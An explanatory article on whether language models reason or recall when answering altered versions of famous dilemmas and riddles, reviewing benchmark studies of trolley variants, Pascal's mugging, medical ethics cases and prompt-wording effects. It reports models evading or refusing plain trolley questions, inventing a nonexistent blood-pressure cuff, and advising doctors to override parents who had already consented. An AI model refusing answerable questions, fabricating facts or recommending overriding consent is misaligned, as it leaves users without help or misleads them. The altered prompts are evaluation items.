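# Textbook answers and altered dilemmas: do language models recall or reason when they reject Pascal's mugging and similar gambles?

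## Famous dilemmas, their usual answers, and how altered versions test a model

Philosophers and economists often study choice with thought experiments, short invented stories that give a person two or three options and fix what follows from each. Some of these stories are famous well outside universities. In the trolley problem, a runaway rail car will kill five people unless a bystander steers it toward one person instead. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and backs the demand with an astronomical promise or threat. The St. Petersburg game is a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite average payoff, though hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Each case has a textbook answer, the response that published discussions most often give or treat as sensible. The textbook answers are to steer the car toward the one person, refuse to give the stranger the money, and pay only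 a small fee to play the game.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text, including a great deal of discussion of these dilemmas. They usually give the textbook answers, with respectable reasons. A model could do this by recall, recognising the names, characters and wording of a case and producing the answer that goes with them. Or it could respond to the structure of the case: the options, outcomes, probabilities, losses and consent that bear on the choice. To find out which, researchers build altered variants, which change a relevant fact in a famous case so that the textbook answer may no longer fit. The question is particularly interesting when a model declines to chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs. It might be following a rule that it would also apply to a charity's budget or a research plan, or it might only have learned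 what people say about Pascal's mugger.

### The switch and the footbridge

The trolley problem grew out of a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the version now known as Switch, an empty runaway boxcar will kill five people on the main track unless a man beside the rails flips a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) discusses a companion case, Footbridge, which has no side track. The man stands on a bridge over the line next to a very large stranger, whose body would stop the car. If he pushes the stranger off, the stranger dies and the five live.

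Both cases trade one life for five, but the usual verdicts differ. Most people think it right to pull the lever and wrong to topple the man, according to a New Statesman (2025) column on thought experiments. Professional philosophers lean the same way. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 of them for *Philosophers on Philosophy*. In the lever case, 63.4% accepted or leaned towards switching and 13.3% towards not switching. In the footbridge case, 22.0% accepted or leaned towards pushing and 56.0% towards not pushing. More than a fifth of respondents gave some other answer in each case.

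The usual verdict against pushing the man in Footbridge has less public support than its fame suggests. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51% endorsed it in Footbridge. The sample was lopsided, which probably affected these percentages. Of those who filled in a follow-up survey, three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. But in all 42 countries, people were more willing to divert the car than to push the man.

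Awad and colleagues name two differences that could explain the order. The death on the side track is a foreseen side effect of saving the five, whereas the large man's death is the means of saving them. Pushing also takes personal force, unlike flipping a switch. Neither difference depends on railways, so someone whose verdicts rest on them should give matching verdicts about, say, a hospital ventilation system, as long as the act, the death and the rescue are related in the same way.

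### Expected value and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging and the St. Petersburg game raise the different problem of how much weight a very small probability deserves. The standard way to weigh probabilities is by expected value. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, an option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected value theory, the option with the larger sum is better.

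Suppose a relief fund can either save 10 lives for certain or take a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit of value, the sure option has an expected value of 10. The gamble has an expected value of 100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100, although it will fail 999,999 times in a million. A larger payoff can make up for worse odds. At one chance in a trillion, the gamble still has the higher expected value if it would save more than 10 trillion lives. In general, a probability *p* of a payoff *V* has a higher expected value than a sure good *v* whenever *V* is larger than *v*/*p*, and if value has no upper limit, some *V* is always large enough.

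The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some payoff is big enough to make the gamble better. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria with certainty or to fund speculative physics, with some minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. Even if that chance were 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, expected value theory (with a theory of value that adds up lives) would still favour the physics. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition. A Pascalian gamble is one like this, whose expected value comes almost wholly from a tiny probability of an enormous outcome.

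Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view "recklessness". In work on moral uncertainty, "fanaticism" often means instead that an ethical theory determines what an agent does even though the agent thinks the theory very unlikely. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a strict theory of duty. The theory of duty still determines the robot's choice, because its values for the options are a thousand times larger. The mechanism is related, but the small number there is a credence in a moral theory, whereas in the tests on language models described below it is the chance of an outcome.

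### How to avoid fanaticism

The oldest proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, the naturalist Buffon endorsed a version later in the century, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended it recently. Wilkinson points out, however, that Smith's preferred version does not rule out fanaticism, because it sets the threshold below the least likely outcome whenever a gamble has finitely many outcomes. Monton argues that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long run of gambles, but nobody gets a run long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion bet.

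One problem with a threshold is that what falls below it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas observe that if someone has an even chance of ten more happy years, those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A strict discounter would have to ignore all of them. To fix this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest playing down the extreme ends of the whole distribution instead of single outcomes, though they think even this view has serious problems.

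Another response keeps the probabilities as they are and caps utility, the number that represents how much an outcome counts. The economist Kenneth Arrow advocated this, and many economists agree with him. Suppose saving 10 lives counts as 10 and no outcome counts as more than 1,000. A one-in-a-million chance can then contribute at most 0.001, however many lives are at stake, so the relief fund should take the sure option. The main objection is that if wonderful things have already happened in remote galaxies, the world may be close to the cap, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find that hard to believe, and they also doubt that extra years of suffering become less bad as they add up.

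Another response is to lower one's credence in the mugger's claim as the claimed stakes rise. On one version, the chance that a given person has the power to affect 10<sup>*n*</sup> people is roughly 1 in 10<sup>*n*</sup>, so a mugger who multiplies the threat by ten also divides its probability by ten and gains nothing. Because this response concerns evidence more than gambling, it does not apply when the odds are known independently of anyone's claims, as with a fair lottery drum. Someone who holds it could therefore accept fanaticism about the lottery without contradiction. A fanatic might also refuse the mugger for reasons unrelated to small probabilities, for example because paying people who make threats is a bad policy. So refusing the mugger does not by itself show that a person or a model rejects fanaticism.

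### The argument for accepting it

The main argument for accepting such gambles proceeds in small steps. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate it with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which looks like a good trade. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the payoff by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

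If every ticket is better than the one before it, and if "better than" is transitive (when A beats B and B beats C, A beats C), then the last ticket is better than the first. This conclusion is fanaticism, and the argument for it does not assume expected value theory. One can avoid it by giving up transitivity, or by accepting what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, the view that at some point in the sequence a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the payoff, however large. Neither option is attractive, though a person might well find one of them easier to accept than the last ticket.

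Wilkinson accepts the conclusion. He concedes that the step-by-step argument alone may not move someone who finds fanaticism more absurd than timidity, so he adds further arguments. He also thinks the intuition against fanaticism deserves little trust, because people generally handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. His point about intuition seems fair but limited, because the experiment shows that people are insensitive to differences between small probabilities but not which way their judgments should be corrected.

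Wilkinson counts few defenders of fanaticism. Pascal, Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek accept fanatical verdicts, mostly because expected value theory requires them to. Nick Bostrom, Nicholas Beckstead and Amanda Askell have treated such verdicts as a reason to reject any theory that implies them. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) discusses two of the newer arguments for it, one from Beckstead and Thomas and one from Wilkinson.

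Other positions fall in between. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2019) argues that a reasonable agent is often permitted, but not required, to decline extreme long shots. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues against requiring agents to decline them. It notes that real long shots seldom look like the relief fund's. A voter, for example, raises a candidate's already middling chance of winning by a minute amount, rather than rescuing a candidate who would otherwise be certain to lose. In such choices, Tarsney argues, an agent who caps utility or uses the repaired form of discounting may be just as fanatical as one who follows expected value theory. He recommends a view on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its rejection.

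Whether to pay Pascal's mugger is still an open question, and the textbook answer, though common, may be wrong. A model's choice to pay or refuse therefore doesn't show whether it reasoned correctly. Researchers can still test whether its answers depend consistently on the facts of the case, without settling the philosophical question.

### Why the original case cannot decide

A model that refuses Pascal's mugger may be recalling the usual answer to this story, or it may be applying a principle, such as ignoring probabilities below one in a billion. Either would lead it to refuse. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating on evidence, the odds of recall against principle after seeing the answer equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of a refusal under recall divided by its probability under principle. Both probabilities are close to one, so their ratio is too, and the odds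 barely change. Asking the same question a thousand times would only show that the model answers it consistently.

Asking the model for its reasons is not much use either, because published discussions of the case contain the reasons along with the verdict. A model could reproduce the argument about thresholds as easily as the refusal.

### Changing the surface and the structure separately

The remedy is to vary surface and structure independently, which gives four kinds of case. In the trolley example, Switch itself has the famous surface and the original structure. The second case keeps the surface but changes the structure by putting one person on the main track and five on the side track, so that pulling the lever kills five to save one. The third keeps the structure but moves the scene to a factory, where gas is leaking into a room with five workers and a valve would send it to a room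 with one. The fourth changes both by swapping the numbers in the factory case.

The same layout works for gambles. In the table, "principle" means principled non-fanaticism, a rule for rejecting Pascalian gambles based on their structure, so it still applies when surface details change.

| Surface | Structure | Example | If the model recalls | If it applies a principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | A mugger promises a vast reward at negligible odds | Refuses | Refuses |
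| Famous | Changed | The same scene, but the reward is likely and the price trivial | Refuses | Accepts |
| Unfamiliar | Original | A crop-research grant with a negligible chance of a vast benefit, against a sure and useful one | No stored answer; could go either way | Takes the sure benefit |
| Unfamiliar | Changed | The same grant, now with good odds | No stored answer; could go either way | Takes the grant |

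The top row is uninformative. In the famous case with changed structure, recall and principle predict opposite answers, and a model that still refuses is behaving as though it had judged the case by its surface features. But a model that passes there has shown only that it takes the odds into account. It might simply maximise expected value, with a learned exception for muggers with hopeless odds.

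The unfamiliar case with the original structure detects this, because a maximiser would take the long-shot grant once nothing in the wording marks it as a famous trap. If a model turns down the mugger but takes an equivalent gamble in a setting that resembles no known puzzle, its non-fanaticism is probably memorised. The bottom row identifies models that avoid every gamble. Such a model would decline the long-shot grant and look principled, but it would also decline the good bet.

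Real models are rarely all-or-nothing, so the natural measure is the share of runs in which a model gives the textbook answer in each cell. A model that applies a principle consistently would have a high share in both cases with the original structure and a low share in both with the changed structure, whatever the surface story. A model that relies purely on recall would have a high share in both cases with the famous wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses the mugger in 95% of runs, still refuses in 60% when the odds turn good, and declines the good grant in 10%. The 50-point gap between the two changed cases estimates how much the famous wording raises the rate of mistaken refusals. This estimate depends on how well the cases match. If the grant story has harder arithmetic or a vaguer payoff than the mugger story, some of the gap will come from that difference.

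The structural change must also matter to the principle being tested, and the disagreement among philosophers makes such a change harder to choose. Raising the probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand may put it above one person's threshold but leave it below another's. Multiplying the payoff by a billion should not sway someone who ignores small probabilities or someone whose utility is already at its ceiling, so a model that gives the same answer after that change may still be following a principle.

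One way around this problem is to alter the case so that hardly anyone disputes the answer. A gamble can be changed so that one option statewise dominates the other, meaning that it pays at least as much in every possible state of the world and more in at least one. The extra payment has to be reasonably likely, because someone who disregards very small probabilities would otherwise ignore it. A moral dilemma can be changed by removing whatever made the choice hard, so that one option has no downside for anyone.

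## Dilemmas with the conflict removed: dead people on the trolley track and parents who consent

Test-writers have removed the conflict from several famous dilemmas, often by changing a single fact. In one variant, the five people on the main trolley track are already dead. In another, a child needs a blood transfusion and the parents consent, though they refuse in the familiar version.

If a model still gives the textbook answer when the conflict has been removed, for example when the people on the trolley track are already dead, it is probably not reasoning from the facts of the case. A model that answers the altered case correctly may still have no principle about tiny probabilities.

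### Five dead people and one living one

*Misguided Attention* (GitHub user cpldcpu, May 2024) collects slightly altered versions of well-known thought experiments, riddles and paradoxes. In its "No Trolley Problem", a runaway trolley is heading towards "five dead people". Pulling a lever would send it onto another track, where "one living person" lies tied up. The model has to say whether it would pull the lever.

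In Switch, five people die if nobody pulls the lever, and one dies if someone does. In the altered variant, the five are already dead, so pulling the lever kills one person and saves nobody. Someone who only wants fewer deaths will leave the lever alone, and so will someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save several. Philosophers who disagree about Switch should therefore agree about this case. One could object that running over corpses also harms the dignity of the dead or their families. An answer might reasonably mention this, but it would be odd to kill someone to prevent it.

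A good answer has to notice that the five people on the track are dead and conclude that diverting the trolley helps no one. A model that relies on recall can fail at either step. The crudest error is to pull the lever because one death is better than five. A model might instead list what a utilitarian and a Kantian would each recommend and conclude that the choice depends on one's values, although the two views don't conflict in this variant. Or it might say that the five are dead and, two sentences later, weigh five lives against one. cpldcpu has seen something similar in responses to these prompts, where conflicting trains of thought alternate in the same text.

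The easiest error for a marker to miss is a correct choice made for the wrong reason. A model might decline to pull the lever on the grounds that nobody may sacrifice one person for five others. The verdict is right, but the model may have recalled the minority view of the original problem.

For that reason it helps to run the prompt alongside Switch, which shows the model's default answer, and a version that swaps the dead and the living. With five living people on the main track and one dead person on the side track, pulling the lever saves five and kills nobody. A model that responds to the facts should recommend pulling the lever when the one is dead, but not when the five are dead. A model that tends not to recommend pulling levers would get the dead-five case right and the dead-one case wrong.

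Two of the collection's logic puzzles are altered in the same way but have no moral content. In the altered Schrödinger's cat, the cat is dead before it goes into the box with the isotope and the poison, and the model must give the probability that it is alive a day later. The answer is zero, whatever the isotope does. In the simplest river-crossing puzzle, a man wants to cross with his sheep in a boat that can carry them both. cpldcpu notes that most models' answers include several trips back and forth, apparently left over from the old puzzle about the farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. Some also include precautions against the man eating the sheep. Both puzzles are easier to mark than the trolley prompt, because a marker can spot a wrong number or a needless trip without judging the model's reasons.

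cpldcpu expects a model to solve each problem as stated, by working through its details, and has set up a benchmark on a subset of the prompts to track progress over time. The collection's front page has informal remarks on many prompts, for example that most models overcomplicate them, but it has no marking rule for the trolley prompt and no list of models that passed or failed it. The prompt is well made, but on its own it doesn't show how any particular model performs.

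A sensible marking scheme would record the verdict and the reason separately. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Riddle Riddle*, using 30 riddles from which they had removed the trick. They coded whether each response was correct and whether the model had taken the question literally or looked for a hidden trick. A language model did most of the coding, and a person independently coded 240 responses. Agreement between the two was at least 0.90 for correctness and 0.81 for the type of reasoning, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A response to the dead-people prompt would likewise get one mark for leaving the lever alone and another for saying that the five cannot be saved.

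### The Einstellung effect

cpldcpu compares these errors to the Einstellung effect, the human habit of applying a learned solution where it does not fit. In the classic demonstration, by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, people measure out water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they can get 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles that all yield to this recipe, they receive jars of 23, 49 and 3 and must measure 20. The recipe still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), and many people use it, although filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker. Some then get stuck on a later puzzle that only the short method solves.

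The habit usually saves effort, because most problems that look familiar are familiar. It causes mistakes when a problem is changed so that the usual method is wrong, but the cues that trigger the method remain. For example, a trolley problem in which the five people are already dead still has the runaway trolley, the lever, the two tracks and the five-to-one ratio, which are all strong cues.

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 multiple-choice medical questions written to provoke the effect in models. One question describes a patient on anticoagulants, drugs that thin the blood and can cause bleeding in the brain, and also states that the patient has no brain. This patient cannot have a brain bleed, but medical texts connect the drugs with brain bleeds so often that a bleed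 is the tempting answer. GPT-4o inferred a possible bleed from the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording.

A model might get a medical question wrong only because it lacks medical knowledge. To make this less likely, Kim and colleagues wrote questions that need at most early clinical training, and kept only those that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate. The four best models, from around the end of 2024, scored between 48% and 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. The questions were evidently not easy for the physicians either, since most of them chose a wrong answer on each of 20 of the 100 questions.

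*The Riddle Riddle* has more direct evidence that models rely on stored solutions than low scores on altered questions, which could have other causes. In one of its riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the horse's name no longer matters. Nine models averaged 84.9% correct on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. Of their errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

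Fascendini and colleagues then gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 would mean no relation) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). Carelessness would not produce this pattern, because a careless reader should do badly on an altered riddle whether or not the original was familiar.

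Still, the change affected the models' answers. They looked for a trick 82.7% of the time when the riddle was genuine and 49.7% of the time when it was altered. If they had relied only on recall, the two figures would have been about the same, so the models seem to have answered partly from memory and partly from the riddle's wording.

cpldcpu remarks that one would expect a computerised reasoner to be free of this fallacy. People can be caught in much the same way, though. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) likens the models' errors on altered riddles to the Moses illusion. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. In both cases a question calls up a learned answer too quickly. People who make this mistake can obviously reason, so an isolated failure of the same sort should not count as proof that a model cannot.

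In the riddle study, people showed the reverse of the models' pattern. The 100 adult participants, who answered on paper with no time limit, got 80.5% of the altered riddles right but only 50.5% of the genuine ones. However, Fascendini and colleagues excluded responses from people who already knew a riddle, and the low score on the genuine riddles suggests that most of these were new to the participants, who would then have had no learned answer to misapply. The models did worse than people on the altered riddles, but nobody knows how well the same people would have done after meeting the originals hundreds of times.

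### A surgeon who is the father, and parents who agree

In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The textbook answer is that the surgeon is his mother, which listeners miss if they assume that surgeons are men. In *ChatGPT-o1 and the Pitfalls of Familiar Reasoning in Medical Ethics*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2024) removed the puzzle by making the father the surgeon and the mother a social worker, with only the boy in the accident. Models still concluded that the surgeon was the mother.

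The same four researchers, Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, published *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* in npj Digital Medicine in July 2025. The paper combines altered puzzles like the surgeon riddle with altered cases from medical ethics. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Mind Matters' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas*, the team ran each question ten times on each of seven models, which makes 70 responses per question.

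The repetition matters because a model's output can vary between runs. Ten runs will almost certainly expose a model that fails most of the time, but they may miss occasional failures. A model that errs 10% of the time has about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting all ten right.

Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Nadkarni and Klang work, describes the results in words rather than numbers. "Some" models said the surgeon must be the boy's mother, even though the text identified the surgeon as his father. In the blood-transfusion case, "many" models recommended overriding a refusal although the parents had consented. The paper's supplementary tables break the mistakes down by model, which matters because "some" of seven models could mean two that always fail or six that fail occasionally. A fixed habit would better explain two models that always fail.

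Like the trolley problem and unlike the surgeon riddle, the original transfusion case contains a real moral conflict. Religious parents refuse a transfusion that would save their child's life. Their authority over the child's treatment is a reason to accept the refusal, the child's life is a reason to override it, and the familiar recommendation is to override it. In the altered version the parents consent, so both reasons favour the transfusion and the doctors should give it.

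When the five people on the trolley track are already dead, the bystander should do the opposite of what the textbook answer recommends, but in the transfusion case the child should get the blood whether the parents refuse or consent. A marker who checked only whether a model recommended the transfusion would therefore miss the error, which is the advice to override parents who have already agreed. That advice could do some harm in a hospital if a doctor called in lawyers or started treating cooperative parents as opponents.

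In a third version of the case, the parents could refuse the transfusion when an equally safe and effective treatment without blood is available. The doctors would then have good reason to use that treatment and respect the refusal, whereas a model relying on recall would still recommend overriding the parents. A grader could count verdicts and rely less on interpreting explanations.

In their 2024 preprint, Soffer and colleagues also describe ethics cases in which a patient had already disclosed the critical information, but models still discussed the standard debate as though the matter were open. This is a milder fault than overriding a refusal that never happened, since a model might include the debate as background for a student. But a doctor who wanted to know what to do next would get an answer to a question the patient had already settled.

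### Could "dead" be a slip?

Pulling the lever in the dead-people case might be a defensible answer for a model to give. Users make typing errors, and far more of them ask about the ordinary trolley problem than about this version. Perhaps a helpful assistant should assume that "dead" is a mistake and answer the question the user probably meant to ask.

Even if altered prompts are rare, a prompt that mentions dead people can be more likely to be deliberate than accidental, because people rarely insert the word "dead" by accident. In a made-up example, 990,000 of a million trolley prompts come from people who want the ordinary problem and 10,000 from people who want an altered version. If one in 10,000 of the first group types "dead" by accident and one in ten of the second group deliberately writes about dead people, there will be 99 accidental mentions and 1,000 deliberate ones, so a mention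 is about ten times as likely to be deliberate.

The rest of the wording makes a slip even less likely. The prompt describes the person on the other track as living, which nobody would bother to say in the ordinary version, so the user would have had to make two mistakes that happen to fit together.

A model that suspects a mistake could also point out that the five people are already dead, answer on that basis, and add what it would recommend if they were alive. If it only discusses saving five lives, its response gives no sign that it considered what the user meant.

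The defence that the user misstated the puzzle is even weaker for the other cases. Nobody states by accident that the parents have consented. The puzzle about the man and his sheep lacks the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, and a user is unlikely to forget all three. *Deflating Deflationism* mentions riddles that stress the surgeon is male, and models still answered "the mother".

A better defence is that the form of the question might reasonably lead a listener to expect a trick. Someone who tells a short story and then asks how it is possible implies that there is something to explain. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a version of this argument, in which looking for a trick is statistically rational if almost every riddle-like question in the training data has one. They reply that, whatever one calls this behaviour, the models are not checking whether the content warrants one.

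This reply seems sufficient if the question is whether a model applies a principle, because a model must make that check to apply a principle consistently when superficial details change. It is less convincing as a criticism of the models as assistants, since a guess based on the form of a question will often be right. In any case, the defence hardly helps with the trolley prompt, which is a question about what to do and doesn't hint at a mystery to explain.

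### Reasoning models and the runs of 2026

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice the altered fact. Once a model has written that the five people are dead, it produces the rest of its response from text that includes that fact. By January 2025, cpldcpu had reported consistent improvement on the collection, especially since OpenAI's o1 models, whose internal reasoning lets them correct earlier mistakes.

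Soffer and colleagues were less impressed with o1, a model of the same kind. In their 2024 tests, it improved only a little on its predecessors and recognised the twist in just a few instances. The reports do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different questions and cpldcpu's remark is about the collection in general. But they give little basis for predicting how o1 would have handled the dead-people prompt.

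A prompt can also make a model go through the facts one at a time. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) works through another altered trolley case, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. The method breaks the problem into parts and supports each deduction with a quotation from the text. The worked example includes the correct deduction, from the words "away from five people", that the five are safe, but another line of the same breakdown places them ahead of the trolley on the track. The problem's confusing wording, which puts the people "upwards of the track", is partly to blame. Even so, the example shows that a list of facts can contain both the altered story and a piece of the old one.

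On the medical questions from Kim and colleagues, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1 scored 52% and 48%, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, both scored 50%. In this rough comparison, reasoning training brought no visible advantage. The comparison may understate the effect of writing out steps, because the prompts encouraged all the models to reason step by step.

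One of o1's mistakes shows how written reasoning can follow a habitual answer instead of correcting it. In a question about a blood-pressure measurement on an amputated limb, o1 recommended rechecking the reading, as doctors often do when a reading is doubtful. It claimed that a specialised cuff could take the pressure on the forehead. No such cuff exists, but the claim made the usual procedure seem possible.

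Two tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are still susceptible to the Einstellung effect, though neither reports results for the trolley prompt or the transfusion case. The benchmark *MedEinst* (January 2026) presents medical cases with subtle evidence against the diagnosis that first comes to mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro's "bias trap rate", the paper's measure of susceptibility, was 60.90%. GPT-5 was also in the group of models with high capability and high bias.

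*MedEinst* argues that larger models learn statistical regularities so well that they become overconfident in their first diagnosis. But it also reports no meaningful correlation between size and robustness, which does not fit easily with the idea that the problem gets worse with size. Kim and colleagues tested older models and found that accuracy generally rose with size within the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families. It is therefore unclear whether larger models will gradually overcome the problem, but *MedEinst* gives reason to doubt that size alone will be enough.

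The June 2026 riddle study covers more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine did significantly worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, but the drop varied greatly. It was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got 91% right across both kinds of riddle, and largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of its responses to altered riddles.

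However, Fascendini and colleagues report that they collected no responses with extended reasoning switched on, and they asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore don't show whether the same models would have noticed that the tricks were missing if they had reasoned for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score suggests that even a quick response need not rely on this kind of recall.

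The reports on the transfusion case date from 2024 and 2025, and cpldcpu's front page gives no error rate for the dead-people prompt, so neither is good evidence that current models fail. This would be easy to test by running each altered case alongside its original, many times per model, with reasoning switched on and off.

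## The trolley problem named and the trolley problem described

A prompt can also keep a dilemma's facts the same but name it instead of describing it. A model that answers based on the dilemma's structure should give the same verdict either way, as long as it can connect the name to those facts.

Wording has affected chatbots' answers to the trolley problem since ChatGPT's first weeks. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT in several ways whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, although the questions were essentially the same.

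### The claim of a utilitarian turn

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model from September 2024, to find out whether models that are better at logic also give more utilitarian answers, meaning answers that minimise total harm even if that violates someone's rights. The psychologist Joshua Greene has a similar theory about people, which connects utilitarian judgments with cool deliberation and judgments based on rights or duties with emotion.

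The prompt for Switch began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then instructed the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The prompt for Footbridge named "the Footbridge Dilemma" and asked whether to push the person off the bridge. Neither prompt described the dilemma, so the death count was a check that the model had identified the right one. Each model received each prompt 1,000 times.

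On Switch, o1-mini answered yes in 99.2% of runs. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% and no in 30.7%, and most of its other responses discussed the dilemma without choosing. On Footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes in 40.1% of runs and no in 19.4%, and refused to answer in 33.1%. Excluding refusals, about 60% of o1-mini's responses were yes.

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's answers had become "decisively more utilitarian" as its capacity grew, but they acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to check whether the answers were consistent.

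### Four versions of each prompt

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study in March 2026 and then varied the prompts. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He kept the same version of GPT-4o and added GPT-4o-mini, a smaller non-reasoning model.

With the original Switch prompt and 1,000 runs per model, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models reappeared. GPT-4o answered yes in 30.3% of runs, o3 in 87.2% and o3-mini in all of them. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes in 99.2%, which weakens the case that reasoning produces the utilitarian answer.

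For the main comparison, Himmelreich ran four versions of each prompt 100 times per model:

- The original version names the case and asks "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?"
- The reversed version is the same except that it asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", in case models favour whichever option comes first.
- The described version drops the name and tells the story, with a runaway trolley, five people tied to the tracks, and either a lever or a large person on a bridge. It still asks "Should I...?"
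- The neutral version keeps the name but asks whether it is morally permissible to pull the lever or push the person, so the user is no longer asking for advice.

Like Pfeffer and colleagues, Himmelreich sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "other" (engaging with the dilemma without choosing) and refusals. The line between the last two categories is blurry. GPT-4o often apologised for being unable to give a simple answer and then discussed the ethics at length, which he counted as "other". Counting every such apology as a refusal would have raised GPT-4o's refusal rate in the 1,000-run test of Switch from 13.7% to 43.6%, but would not have changed the yes and no figures.

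The table therefore combines the two. Each cell gives the percentage of runs with a yes, a no, and no verdict, in that order.

| Case | Model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | GPT-4o | 14 / 17 / 69 | 14 / 14 / 72 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Switch | GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 12 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Switch | o3-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
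| Switch | o3 | 86 / 0 / 14 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 97 / 1 / 2 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

With 100 runs per cell, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way.

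### Why GPT-4o seldom said yes to the lever

GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of runs with the original prompt, 100% with the described one and 99% with the neutral one. Most of the difference comes from responses that gave no verdict. With the original prompt, 48% of responses were evasive, 21% were refusals and 17% were a clear no, so the low rate of yes answers doesn't mean that GPT-4o usually objects to pulling the lever.

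Himmelreich attributes this evasion to the request for advice, which he thinks triggers safety behaviour that has little to do with the model's moral judgment. That can't be the whole explanation, because the described prompt also includes the question "Should I pull the lever?" and GPT-4o said yes every time. The name alone doesn't cause the evasion either, since the neutral prompt includes it. GPT-4o seems to have become evasive only when a prompt both named the case and contained a request for advice. Perhaps such a prompt leaves the user's situation unclear, as some responses did ask which scenario the user meant.

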